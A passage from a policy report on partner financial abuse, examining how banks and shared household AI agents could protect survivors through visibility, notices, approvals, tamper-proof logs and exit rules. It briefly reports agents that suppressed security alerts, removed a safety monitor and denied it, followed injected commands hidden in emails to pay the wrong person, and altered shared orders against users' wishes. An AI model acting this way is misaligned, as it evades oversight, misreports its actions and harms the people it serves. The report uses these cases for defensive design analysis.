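Cost is the most straightforward objection, at least to safe mode and private interviews. Other changes cost far less. RegTech Analyst's *UK banks urged to redesign tech to tackle economic abuse* quotes a speaker who gave the example of asking one extra question when a couple open a joint account. Banks can also share tools, as Westpac did. The harder problem is that the bank pays for the safeguard, while the survivor bears most of the loss without one. A bank that rarely looks for abuse will find few cases, and may conclude that it has no reason to spend the money. Regulation would help because each bank would know its competitors had to pay too.

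Banks owe a duty to both holders of a joint account, which is a strong reason not to give one partner's money to the other when an employee believes her story. It is a much weaker reason not to offer separate logins, separate postal addresses or an equal limit on withdrawals, since these protect both partners without anyone having to decide which of them is the abuser. Banks could introduce such features for everyone and leave the difficult judgements to specialist staff.

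False claims are a more serious concern now that banks can close an account for abuse, because an abuser could accuse his partner first. The committee recommended that banks accept anonymous reports of financial abuse and respond by contacting the customer at once, preferably in person. If the report is false, a conversation does less damage than closing the account. But a sudden request to visit the branch could alert an abusive partner, so staff would need a cover story like the ones Beyond Bank collects. Banks should require much stronger evidence to close an account or move a debt than to send letters to a different address.

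Training is also uneven. The Finance Sector Union told the inquiry that its members valued the in-depth sessions on abuse, but that most frontline staff did not receive them. The first person a survivor reaches by phone may therefore give a dangerous answer, even if a specialist team would give a careful one.

Customer-owned banks argued, in evidence quoted by the Parliament of Australia, that banks alone cannot solve the problem. A bank cannot make a home safe, but banks could do more by working together. If Mark and Nadia use different banks, hers can hide his messages, but only his can warn him or stop him from sending them. Without a common standard, her complaint may never reach his bank. The parliamentary committee therefore asked the banking association to set minimum standards on abusive messages for every institution that takes deposits, including non-members.

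## What does a household AI agent change?

A household AI agent is an AI system that serves several members of a home and can read financial data or act on accounts for them. Companies already sell these capabilities, mostly in separate products. Chat assistants read a customer's bank accounts, home assistants shop for several people, and a few finance apps move money automatically. If one agent did all of this, an abuser could track his partner's spending by asking the agent instead of reading the statements himself.

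### What assistants can do with money

The best-known chat assistants can read bank accounts but cannot pay from them. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes a service that lets users in the United States link their accounts through Plaid, a company that passes bank data to apps. ChatGPT can then sort their spending into categories, list their subscriptions and bills, and answer questions about them. It cannot move money, pay a bill or change an account's settings.

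Anthropic launched a similar service for paying American subscribers in November 2026. Its assistant, Claude, can look for unusual charges (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). It can also read up to two years of transactions and pick out bills that have gone up (Engadget, *Now Claude can help with your finances too*). Meta's agent, Muse, also links to bank accounts through Plaid (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits*).

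Large American banks want to limit agents to reading account data. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes several setting this limit within one week in October. Exame's *Claude Personal Finance* (2026) lists JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America among the banks that have restricted payments by other companies' agents.

Some finance companies let their own agents do more. Wealthsimple's assistant, Penny, prepares transfers for its Canadian customers, but they have to press send themselves, according to Head Topics' *Wealthsimple launches AI assistant Penny for banking and trading tasks*. The budgeting company Rocket Money's agent, Rowan, texts customers when it finds a way to save money and then acts on it, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026). PYMNTS also reports that the start-up Rivo moves idle balances into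 US government debt and brings the money back in time for bills.

An agent that makes payments needs a way to prove that somebody authorised them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard for this. In the current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user signs a digital "mandate" on a screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model. If she is present, she approves the final basket and the payment. Otherwise, she signs limits in advance, and the agent itself later signs the purchase. The shop and the payment companies also use ordinary code to check the purchase against her limits, so the limits should hold even if the language model makes a mistake.

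The mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence in a dispute. But AP2 is designed for a single "User", and none of its five roles is for a second account holder. If an abuser signed a mandate on his partner's unlocked phone, the record might look like proof that she had agreed, just as a forced approval of a joint transfer might.

### Who controls a shared assistant

Several people may use a home assistant, but its account usually gives one person more power than the rest. The table shows how three of these accounts work.

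| Account | Who is in charge | What other adults can see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Family | The Organizer, who invites and removes members | The second adult can see the Organizer's card details and may be able to buy things with the card. Members can see one another's orders, except gifts and orders the buyer has hidden. |
| Shared Alexa account | The account owner, who invites other adults | They get their own profiles and can manage devices and shared features, including buying by voice. |
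| Google Home | Any Admin, and there can be several | Admins can see camera and presence history and remove anyone. Ordinary Members can see the history only if an Admin allows it. |

Each member of an Amazon Family decides whether to share their own orders, and Amazon lets them hide a single order at checkout. A survivor could use this to hide the purchase of a second phone from her partner. If her partner is the Organizer, he can still remove her from the group.

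Alexa+, the AI version of Amazon's home assistant, makes shared control more likely because it does not let people switch between accounts on one device. One option Amazon recommends is registering every device in the home to a single "primary" account, ideally the one that already has the most devices. In many homes, this will be the account of whoever bought the devices. Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App* explains that the owner can then invite other adults without sharing the password.

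Google suggests Admin access for "trusted partners", which gives both people equal control but also lets either remove the other, even the person who set up the home. Google notifies anyone who is removed, so a survivor cannot remove her abuser without his knowing. If she instead leaves the home in the app, he loses access to any locks, cameras and thermostats she set up, and he would probably notice that too.

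### How an agent differs from a bank app

Suppose Nadia and Mark, the couple in the earlier examples, live in the United States, where the bank-linked assistants are available. Mark can already see their joint account in his bank app. But to discover that Nadia has been to a lawyer, he has to open the app, scroll through the payments and recognise the firm's name. An agent changes this in five ways.

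A household AI agent combines information that used to be kept in separate places. ChatGPT can use data from a linked bank account together with a credit report and whatever the user has told it about their life. Mark can link the joint account by signing in through Plaid. The steps OpenAI lists do not include asking the other owner, although a bank may have its own rule.

The credit report could matter even more than the bank account, because ChatGPT can alert the user to a new credit application, account or address. If Nadia connects her own report, she may learn that Mark has applied for a loan in her name. Experian, the credit bureau that supplies the report, asks for personal details and a verification code before connecting it. But if Mark knew the details and could read the code on her phone, he might connect her report to his own ChatGPT account. He could then learn from an alert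 that she had moved.

An agent also stores what users tell it. ChatGPT can save "financial memories", and one of OpenAI's examples is "My rent is split with my partner". According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), linking new questions to old remarks is part of the appeal. Suppose Nadia asks in March how much she would need for a deposit on a flat, then disconnects her bank in April. OpenAI deletes the synced account data within 30 days, but her question stays in the chat history until she deletes it, and she has to delete any saved memories separately. Google's home assistant also stores questions, by default for 18 months, in the account of the person whose voice it recognised, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

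Third, an agent can answer questions that no app screen was designed to answer. Google's assistant can search recordings from home cameras, and Google suggests asking it "What happened while I was at work today?" (quoted in Droid Life, 2026). The person in charge of the home can limit these searches to people whose voices the assistant recognises (Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*), but Mark's voice would be one of them. This is also a problem for safety by design, because nobody can list every question Mark might ask an agent, whereas an engineer can work through every screen of a bank app from an abuser's point of view, as Freed and colleagues proposed.

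A bank app requires an amount and a recipient, but an agent may be given a loose instruction such as "stop us wasting money" and have to work out what to do. It might cancel the phone plan Nadia uses, or treat the $600 she has saved so she can leave as idle cash and invest it. It could do either without anyone telling it to harm her, and Mark might first learn of the $600 when the agent reports the move.

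Finally, an agent can mistake who is speaking. Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* describes how the assistant gave away a birthday surprise in the reviewer's home and warns that anyone in the room can ask for the order history. Voice profiles limit this risk, but not in typed conversations, where the assistant assumes that whoever is holding the phone owns it. An agent can also mistake text it reads for an instruction from its user. Exame gives the example of a command hidden in an email or website that leads an agent to pay the wrong person. A partner who can send Nadia a payment can also send text for her agent to read.

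### The four aims, with an agent

The clinic records, the complaints and the audit of 30 apps all predate these services, so they contain no case of an abuser using one. The table applies the four aims of financial abuse to the abilities described above and separates documented facts from inferences.

| Aim | What an abuser might ask for | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Purchases on a partner's stored card | Amazon shares the Organizer's card with the second adult. Abusers in the clinic records used survivors' cards and shopping accounts. | An agent would make such purchases easier or harder to trace. |
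| Monitor | A report of anything unusual in a partner's spending | Assistants can find unusual charges. Abusers follow transactions by hand. | Abusers will ask agents to do it, and agents will comply. |
| Restrict | A cap on what a partner may buy, or removal of items from a shared basket | In tests, agents changed shared orders against another user's wishes. | An abuser could use this to control food or travel. |
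| Sabotage | Cancellation of a service a partner relies on | Rowan can act on a customer's subscriptions. | An abuser could present the cancellation as a saving. |

Monitoring is the most likely of the four in the near future because it needs only read access, which banks still allow. Suppose Mark asks an agent to tell him about anything unusual in Nadia's spending. It would compare each new transaction with her habits and might flag the ones a survivor makes when she is preparing to leave, such as a lawyer's fee, a purchase at a pharmacy across town or a larger cash withdrawal than normal.

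The request is often harmless. A survivor could make it about her own account and might discover within days that an abuser had switched her subscriptions to more expensive versions. On a joint account, the agent would read the same transactions for either partner and could infer little about the motive from the wording of the request.

Tracking a partner's spending also used to take effort, which limited how closely an abuser could do it. Once he has asked an agent to report every payment, he can monitor them all without opening the app.

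### Can an agent keep one user's information from another?

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on serving several people at once. In the privacy test, each model guarded confidential information, such as a company salary database that an HR director was allowed to see and an engineer was not. A separate language model played the users, some of whom falsely claimed to have permission or tried to trick the model through role-play. Each model received one score out of 100 for withholding the data from unauthorized users and another for helping authorized ones.

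Few models did well on both privacy and usefulness. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, because it withheld a great deal of information from people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, scored 77.3 for privacy and 97.5 for usefulness, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best balance, with 98.1 and 92.9. Both kinds of error could hurt a survivor, because a model that leaks information might reveal her plans and one that refuses too often might keep her from her own account information.

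Privacy also tended to get worse during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. The decline was usually steepest in the first six rounds and then levelled off, so it does not show what would happen over years of daily use. Still, a test with only one question would have made the model look safer than it was.

Another test gave the models conflicting instructions. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asked to continue it, and the model had to choose which instructions to accept. The researchers scored the choices with a measure called F1, which penalises both accepting a wrong instruction and refusing a right one. A model that accepted three of four right instructions and one wrong one would score 75 out of 100. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9.

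Models carried out the right instructions less reliably when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from 2025, it fell from 86% to 62%.

These tests had right answers because every user had a rank and every record had a list of people allowed to see it. A couple has no such ranks or lists. Nadia and Mark both own the joint account, so both may see its transactions, and neither outranks the other. Yang and colleagues warn against treating seniority as a recommendation, and say that authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent.

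Their mathematical description of the problem shows why the rules matter so much. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of benefits to its users. With two users this is

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U is how much each person gains or loses and w is how much weight they carry. Suppose telling Mark about the lawyer's fee is worth 10 to him and costs Nadia 8. With equal weights of 0.5, the sum is 5 − 4 = 1, which is more than the zero for saying nothing, so the agent tells him. Treating the two of them equally does not protect her. The description therefore adds rules that forbid some actions whatever the sum, such as revealing private information to someone without permission. The researchers wrote those rules for their tests. In a home, the person who set up the account may write them.

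The models also relied on name labels to identify who was speaking. The interfaces had no separate place for each user's messages, so the researchers put them all in one place and labelled them with names. If Mark typed on Nadia's phone, the label would be wrong, and even a model with a perfect privacy score could give him her information.

### One agent for the couple, or one each?

Nadia's secrets might be safer if each partner had their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents with a shared one, though not for couples. In its 77 scenarios, people competed for something limited, such as a computing budget, clinic appointments, a place in a software release or a group booking. Either a single "coordinator" served everyone or each person had their own agent, and in some runs the separate agents could message one another. The researchers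 tested up to five models in each setting.

The coordinator produced better results for the group in all four settings. For example, when researchers shared a computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as a coordinator, compared with 30% for separate Opus 5 agents that could message one another.

The setting closest to a home involved groups of 4, 8 or 16 people who shared a food order with a spending cap, or split the cost of a booking. One person made a specific request, such as only a side dish, and the researchers checked whether the final order respected it. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

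Timing seems to explain part of the gap. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. The researchers then reran failed cases with a rule that no agent could check out until it had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the rule.

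The separate agents also interfered with one another. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order against the person's request, for instance by removing an item they wanted. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unsupported claim about a person. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, to identify these claims and did not check its judgements against human ones. If Mark's agent falsely told him that Nadia had agreed to a payment or gone somewhere, the error could put her in danger.

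Separate agents can outperform a coordinator. In the clinic setting, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. But even if the coordinator consistently did better, that would not show which design is best for a couple in which one partner is abusive.

The users in these scenarios wanted different things, but their requests left room for useful compromises, and none of them was trying to control another. An agent scores well by satisfying the group or honouring a request. If Mark asked an agent to keep spending on Nadia's food below $40 a week, it would score well for reliably doing so, even though this would harm her. Every group also had at least four people, so the results provide little evidence about households of two.

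A coordinator also receives everyone's requests in one place. That helps when four friends are ordering dinner, because the agent can see that one of them wants only a side dish. But if Nadia asks the same agent how to pay for a flat, it has access to her plan when Mark asks why she is saving. She would be relying on the model not to tell him, and judging by the privacy scores, most models would sometimes reveal it.

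If Nadia had her own agent, her questions would no longer appear in that shared conversation, but Mark's agent could still read the joint account and might interfere with her agent's work. In the computing test, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did, so Nadia's protection could depend on which model Mark chose. If Mark knew her phone's PIN, he could also open her agent and ask it what she had been planning.

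## Do the five safeguards work for a household AI agent?

The safeguards can work for a household agent when a bank or ordinary software enforces them, as either could do with a transfer limit. They are much weaker when they depend on what a language model outputs or infers, such as when an agent has to keep one partner's plans from the other. No known study has tested any of them with couples who share an agent. The test results below come from simulated workplaces, and the rest of this section is reasoning about design.

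### A £2,000 transfer

Suppose Nadia and Mark live in Britain and share an agent that can pay from their joint account, which most current assistants can't do. The account holds £2,400, and an £850 mortgage payment is due on Friday. On Monday, Mark gives the agent access to the account. On Thursday night he types, "Move £2,000 from the joint account to mine, and don't mention it to Nadia."

Without safeguards, the agent makes the transfer, which leaves £400 in the account, and the mortgage payment fails. If Nadia asks what went wrong, the agent may tell her only that the balance was too low.

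Nadia might send the same message if she were about to flee. The agent cannot tell from the message who is abusing whom, so a safeguard that works only if the agent guesses correctly is of limited use.

AI developers' published rules do not settle whose instructions an agent should follow when partners disagree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, an app's developer or a user. When two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. If Nadia told the agent in March to check with both of them before moving more than £500, Mark's message on Thursday could override that instruction.

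Another rule in the same document could give the opposite result. An agent must keep to the limits it has agreed with a user unless the "original user or developer" approves a change. Nadia's limit might therefore hold if she set up the agent, but if Mark set it up, he could lift the limit himself. Neither rule depends on who owns the money. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to the document in August 2026, but none of the listed changes concerns people sharing an assistant.

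Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that build products with Claude, then users. Nadia and Mark therefore rank equally if both use the agent. If only Mark uses it, Nadia is a third party, and Claude should still care about her wellbeing but does not represent her.

Nadia has more protection as a user. By default, Claude should not deceive users in ways that could cause them real harm, even if a business tells it to. Applied to a couple, this rule would stop the agent from lying to her about the transfer. It is less clear whether the agent would have to tell her before she asked.

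### Separate memories and shared facts

Separate logins carry over from banking almost unchanged. Nadia's questions, saved memories and personal accounts should require her login, and the agent should not load them when Mark is using it.

*Harness-MU* (2026), a proposed control system for agents with several users, sets this out formally. Each user has a private store, and a permission rule assigns each user a 1 or a 0 for each piece of information. Mark would get a 1 for the joint balance and a 0 for Nadia's question about renting a flat. The agent then builds the model's input separately for each user. A company can set these permissions, but a couple would have to agree on harder cases, such as whether Mark can see a receipt for something Nadia bought with joint money.

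Keeping her secrets away from the model probably works better than relying on it to withhold them. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the model could read the confidential information and had to decide whom to tell. By the end of the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had disclosed something to an unauthorised person in 36% of cases. GPT-5.2 disclosed nothing, but failed to serve 55% of the authorised requests properly.

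Giving each person a separate conversation does not solve this if the model can still read everything. When the researchers left the attacker alone with the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guarded the information better than it had with other users present, but GPT-5.2 leaked protected details in 32% of conversations, up from none.

Permissions also cannot stop an agent from working out a secret from facts that both partners are allowed to see. Suppose the joint account shows three Saturday train tickets to Leeds and a deposit on a storage unit, and the shared calendar shows that Nadia has taken the following Monday off. If Mark asks whether she is planning to move out, the agent could answer "probably" without opening anything private.

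A refusal can also reveal Nadia's plans. If the agent refuses to discuss them only when she has some, Mark can tell from the refusal that she does. The agent should give the same reply to every question of this kind, whether or not she has plans.

Nadia's private information can also affect an answer that does not mention it. Suppose Mark asks whether the household can afford a holiday, and the agent says yes only because it has counted the £600 Nadia is hiding. A developer could test for this by asking the question again with her private store emptied. If the substance of the answer changes, the answer is revealing something about what the store contains. The test would not catch the train tickets, because they appear in the joint account both times.

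A household agent could answer questions about an account, such as which bills have gone up, but refuse questions about where another adult goes or what she is planning. Mark would then have to go back to reading the statement himself. He could still copy it into a different chatbot, and no existing control lets Nadia limit what software infers from data Mark is entitled to hold. The problem also extends beyond couples. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants designed for one person, lists a paper called *Your Permission Leaks My Data*.

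Mark's request for secrecy is a visibility setting as well. Under the rule proposed earlier for banks, he could keep a conversation about his own savings private but could not hide a withdrawal from joint money. The agent should say so before it acts:

> I can ask the bank to make this transfer, but I can't hide it from the other account holder. Do you want to continue?

### New links, standing instructions and a new owner

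The rules for bank alerts still apply. A notice should go to the person the change affects, including at her old contact details, and whoever made the change should not be able to silence it. OpenAI already does part of this for organisations. When an administrator changes a user's email address, OpenAI notifies the previous address, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes.

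An agent creates some new events that deserve a notice:

- A new account link: the agent can now read the joint account or pay from it.
- A standing instruction: the agent will keep doing something until somebody stops it, such as moving everything above £1,500 to Mark's savings each month.
- A change of owner: a different person now controls the agent's account and can remove the others.

In the £2,000 case, Nadia would hear on Monday that an agent could pay from the joint account. If she saw and understood the message, she would have three days to ask the bank about it or move some money.

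The bank or the AI company has to send the notice, because Nadia cannot rely on the agent to decide that she ought to know. OpenAI tells its models never to contact another person on their own initiative to sort out a user's difficulty with that person. This rule is sensible because an agent that messaged people unasked could expose a survivor's plans.

Standing instructions are the hardest to announce. The bank can see that an agent has access to the account, but not what Mark has told it to do. The AI company has his instruction but may not know that the account has a second owner, or how to reach her safely. The bank would need to tell the AI company that the account is joint, and the AI company would need to tell the bank about any standing instruction to move money out of it. No company appears to offer this yet.

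Some instructions should stay private. If Nadia asks for a warning when the balance drops below £1,000, telling Mark would reveal that she is watching for a withdrawal. The agent could keep that instruction private because it only gives an owner information about her own account. An instruction to move joint money, or to report on a named adult, should trigger a notice. Mark could avoid the notice for reports on a named adult by asking about "the joint account" instead of naming Nadia.

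### Approval outside the conversation

A signing rule carries over well if the bank applies it to the payment and ignores how the request arose. Suppose each partner can move up to half the balance alone. The bank would handle Mark's transfer in four steps:

1. The agent requests £2,000 under Mark's login.
2. The bank adds up his recent withdrawals and works out that he can take £1,200 without Nadia.
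3. It asks her, in her own banking app, to approve the remaining £800.
4. It pays that £800 only if she passes the bank's own identity check and agrees.

Even if Mark told the agent that Nadia had already agreed, or the agent misread an old message from her, the bank would still wait for her answer.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, announced for some American subscribers in November 2026, does something similar for one person. Before an agent buys anything, the user must check the seller, the items, the total and the card, then approve with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI also keeps the real card number from the agent. The description does not mention a second person's approval, so the wallet would not protect a joint owner.

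Written instructions to the model are a poor substitute for a check like this. Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of users and their authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B's accuracy in carrying out the right instructions rose from 60.2% to 67.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 73.7% to 68%. The changes for the other two models could be due to chance.

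The researchers also tried removing the lower-ranking users' requests before they reached two of the models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 15.3 points. Qwen3-30B's fell by 5.2 points, which could be chance, but the researchers point out that filtering can remove context a model needs. The two experiments show why an instruction such as "always ask Nadia first" is not a dependable control, but neither tested a bank's check, which would apply after the model had finished.

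For agents, the approval rule needs to change in two ways, covering who may approve and how often the bank asks. If Nadia has her own agent to handle routine requests, Mark's agent might ask it for £800 and get approval before she has read the request. For joint money, the bank should accept approval only from Nadia herself. It should also ask rarely, since OpenAI warns that repeated requests for trivial steps can train people to confirm everything.

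The other is permission given in advance. OpenAI suggests recording an agent's limits in a fixed format that includes the tools it may use, the most it may spend and the latest time it may act. A couple could apply the rule proposed for joint accounts to this record. Either partner could tighten the limits as far as a fixed minimum, but both would have to agree to loosen them. Anthropic already tells Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock new behaviour than about those that make it more careful.

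Many harmful actions do not involve a new payment. Mark could tell the agent to cancel Nadia's phone contract or take her food out of a shared shopping basket, and no bank could stop it. The phone company or the shop would have to check with the person who uses the service, but it may have details only for the person who pays.

### Records the agent cannot change

The bank's entry for a payment needs little alteration. It should still show the time, the login, the device and the destination. An agent adds a step between the person and the payment, so the entry should also say which agent acted and who gave it permission:

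> Thursday, 11.06 pm: £2,000 was sent from the joint account ending 4471 to M. Reed. An agent made this transfer under Mark's login, using access granted from that login on Monday.

The agent should not write this entry or be able to edit it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had suppressed security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. OpenAI also reported that another agent had removed a safety monitor and wrongly denied it. An agent keeping its own log might similarly treat "don't mention it" as a reason to leave out the transfer.

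The bank can instead write its entry when the request arrives. Ordinary software at the AI company can record Mark's instruction before the model reads it, and a shared reference number can link the two entries. Each entry could contain a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If anyone changed or deleted Thursday's entry, the codes after it would no longer match. The mismatch would expose the tampering, but the entries would not prove that Mark was the person typing.

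Mark's exact words would be valuable evidence for Nadia, because a transfer he asked the agent to keep secret is hard to explain as an ordinary one. But if each partner could read the other's instructions, Mark could read hers. Both should see the amount and destination of each transfer and whose login the agent used. The company could store the wording of the instructions separately and release it only after trained staff had checked who was asking and why.

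There is not yet a good way to record what an agent has inferred. If it told Mark that Nadia was probably leaving, the bank's records would not show it. The AI company could save the question and answer, but it would then be storing the conclusion that put Nadia in danger. Asking the model to explain its answer afterwards would only produce more text, which might be wrong. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking where information and instructions came from and keeping auditable records of each user's data, but they did not test either measure.

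### Leaving a shared agent

The principle that either partner can leave but not remove the other works for an agent as well as for a joint account. But closing Nadia's login is only part of leaving, because the agent may still have access to her bank account and keep her instructions and history.

The bank should cancel the digital keys that let the agent into her accounts. Telling the agent to forget them is not enough, since another app or agent working for it may have its own access. If Mark then asks why her calendar has disappeared, the agent can say "That account isn't connected", as it would if the connection had expired.

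Standing instructions need to stop on the day Nadia leaves. Otherwise, the agent might move her next wages into savings that Mark controls, or keep sending him a weekly report about her card. OpenAI requires every agreed set of limits to include an expiry time, after which the agent stops until somebody renews them. Any other agents working for it must obey requests to stop. An automatic expiry would end even an instruction that Nadia had forgotten or never knew about. It could also stop the mortgage payment, so the bank should take over essential bills before the agent loses access.

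Dividing the agent's memory is much harder than dividing £2,400. Suppose the agent has saved this note: "They need a bigger flat, but Nadia can't afford more than £1,100 a month alone." Mark learns Nadia's budget if each partner gets a copy, but Nadia loses part of her plan if the agent deletes the note.

Software could separate Mark and Nadia's histories more safely if every memory had a label from the start showing who supplied it and whom it concerned. Each partner could keep the memories they had supplied about themselves, and both could keep the records of joint accounts up to the day Nadia left. The agent should stop using notes it had inferred about the other person. Deleting those notes immediately might destroy evidence that Mark had been monitoring her, so the company could seal them for a limited period. Few couples would have labels this precise, and a language model sorting years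 of unlabelled notes would make mistakes.

### What happens to the £2,000?

The table follows Mark's message on Thursday through each safeguard alone and then all five.

| Safeguards | The money | What Nadia learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | £2,000 goes. The mortgage payment fails. | The agent may leave the transfer out of its answers. |
| Visibility only | £2,000 goes. The mortgage payment fails. | The agent must tell her about the transfer if she asks. |
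| Notice only | £2,000 goes unless she acts before Thursday. | On Monday, she hears that an agent can pay from the account. |
| Approval only | Mark gets £1,200. The mortgage payment goes through, leaving £350. | The bank asks her about the other £800. |
| Log only | £2,000 goes. The mortgage payment fails. | She can show that an agent moved it under Mark's login. |
| Exit only | £2,000 goes. If she leaves before Friday's payment, she gets £200, or £400 if the bank counts his withdrawal against his half. | She learns about the transfer when she asks for her share. |
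| All five | Mark gets £775. The bank pays the mortgage, and Nadia can leave with £775. | She hears about the agent on Monday and the request on Thursday, and has a record of both. |

With all five safeguards, the bank sets aside £850 for the mortgage before it works out what each partner can take. That leaves £1,550, or £775 each, and the other £1,225 of Mark's request waits for Nadia's approval. Approval is the main protection for the money. Notice gives her time to prepare, and the log helps her if the bank later disputes what happened.

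Mark could still defeat the combination by unlocking her phone or frightening her into approving the rest.

If Nadia sent the same message because she was fleeing, she would get £775 too. But the request for the other £1,225 would reach Mark on Thursday night, perhaps while she was still in the house. Before contacting the bank, the agent should tell whoever is asking that trying to withdraw more than £775 will send the other owner a request. Nadia could then withdraw only £775 and Mark would get no request, although he might see the withdrawal when he next checked the account.

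### Should an agent act on suspected abuse?

A neutral rule gives an abuser the same £775 as a survivor. An agent that could recognise abuse might do better, but it would often be wrong, as a bank's detection program would be. Suppose 10,000 couples use an agent and 5% of them, or 500, are in an abusive relationship. Assume that the agent flags 80% of those couples and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

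- Correct flags: 80% of 500 is 400.
- False alarms: 10% of 9,500 is 950.
- Total flags: 1,350, of which 950, or about 70%, are wrong.

The agent would also miss 100 abusive relationships. The result depends on these rates, which are assumed rather than taken from tests. If 15% of the couples were in an abusive relationship, about 41% of the flags would be wrong. If 5% were, the agent could wrongly flag only about 4% of the other couples for half its flags to be right.

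An agent can also check far more often than a bank employee could. If it checked every month and each result were independent, it would flag 72% of the couples without abuse at least once in a year. The real figure would be lower, because the same couples' unusual habits would tend to trigger it each time, but frequent checking would still add false alarms.

An agent that correctly flags abuse can still misidentify the abuser. If it picked the wrong partner in a quarter of the 400 correct cases, it would treat 100 survivors as abusers. Only 300 of its 1,350 flags, or 22%, would then be right about both the abuse and the abuser.

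Mistakes like this are likely because the agent depends on what people tell it. Mark might complain every day that Nadia is hiding money, while she says nothing because he reads her messages. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may favour whoever sounds more assertive if it has no explicit rule for resolving conflicts. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less accurate when people with junior job titles had the most authority, which suggests that it relied partly on assumptions about status. A model could similarly assume that the partner who earns more has more authority, though nobody has tested this.

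Recent research on partner abuse and chatbots is mostly about what the chatbots say. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examines their answers to questions about abuse through technology. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) covers online support more broadly, and the standard advice to change a password is an example of what its title describes. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) is about conversational AI repeating the language abusers use. This work matters for any agent that offers help, but a good answer to a survivor's question would not show that an agent could identify an abuser from a couple's bank records.

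Developers already limit what a model should do about wrongdoing. OpenAI, for example, says its models must not act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", which includes reporting people on their own initiative. The company itself may refer a case to the police after human review if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, but a quiet transfer of £2,000 would not normally qualify.

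Anthropic does not want Claude to assist someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. If Mark wrote "move the money so she can't leave", the agent could refuse without deciding whether the relationship is abusive. But he could start again and ask for the same transfer without giving the reason.

### Fixed rules, private help and trained people

Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, but says rules make more sense when errors would do serious harm, judgement may be unreliable, or people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. All of these apply to joint money in an abusive relationship. A limit of £775 for each partner does not depend on which of them gives the more convincing account, and Nadia can find out in advance how it will apply.

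Fixed rules should therefore control payments and access, even though they will allow some abuse. Mark can withdraw his share every month and spend it on himself while Nadia buys the food. The limit also doesn't stop threats at home. An agent could freeze Mark's money if it judged him abusive, but on the figures above, such judgments would usually be wrong.

A private offer of help does less damage when the suspicion of abuse is mistaken. Most of the 950 couples flagged by mistake could ignore a message about money worries or feeling unsafe. The danger for Nadia is that Mark will read it, especially if the agent shows it only to people it suspects are being abused. Every user should have the same help page, and the agent should be able to answer questions about it without saving them to a shared history. The page should not give anyone extra powers over the account, because an abuser posing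 as a victim will find it too.

Anthropic says Claude should always give users basic safety information or refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. An agent should do this if Nadia says she is in danger, without first trying to find out whether Mark is an abuser. It should not message Mark to ask for his version of events.

Trained people can judge a situation better than an agent, but sending them every flag would waste much of their time and pass private information to a stranger without anyone's consent. At 30 minutes each, the 1,350 flags would take 675 hours, 475 of them on couples with no abuse. Outside an emergency, the agent should make a referral only when a user asks for one, and let the user choose how and when the worker makes contact. The worker can then find out whether Nadia is alone, how much money she needs before Friday and what Mark will do when he sees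 that the money is gone.
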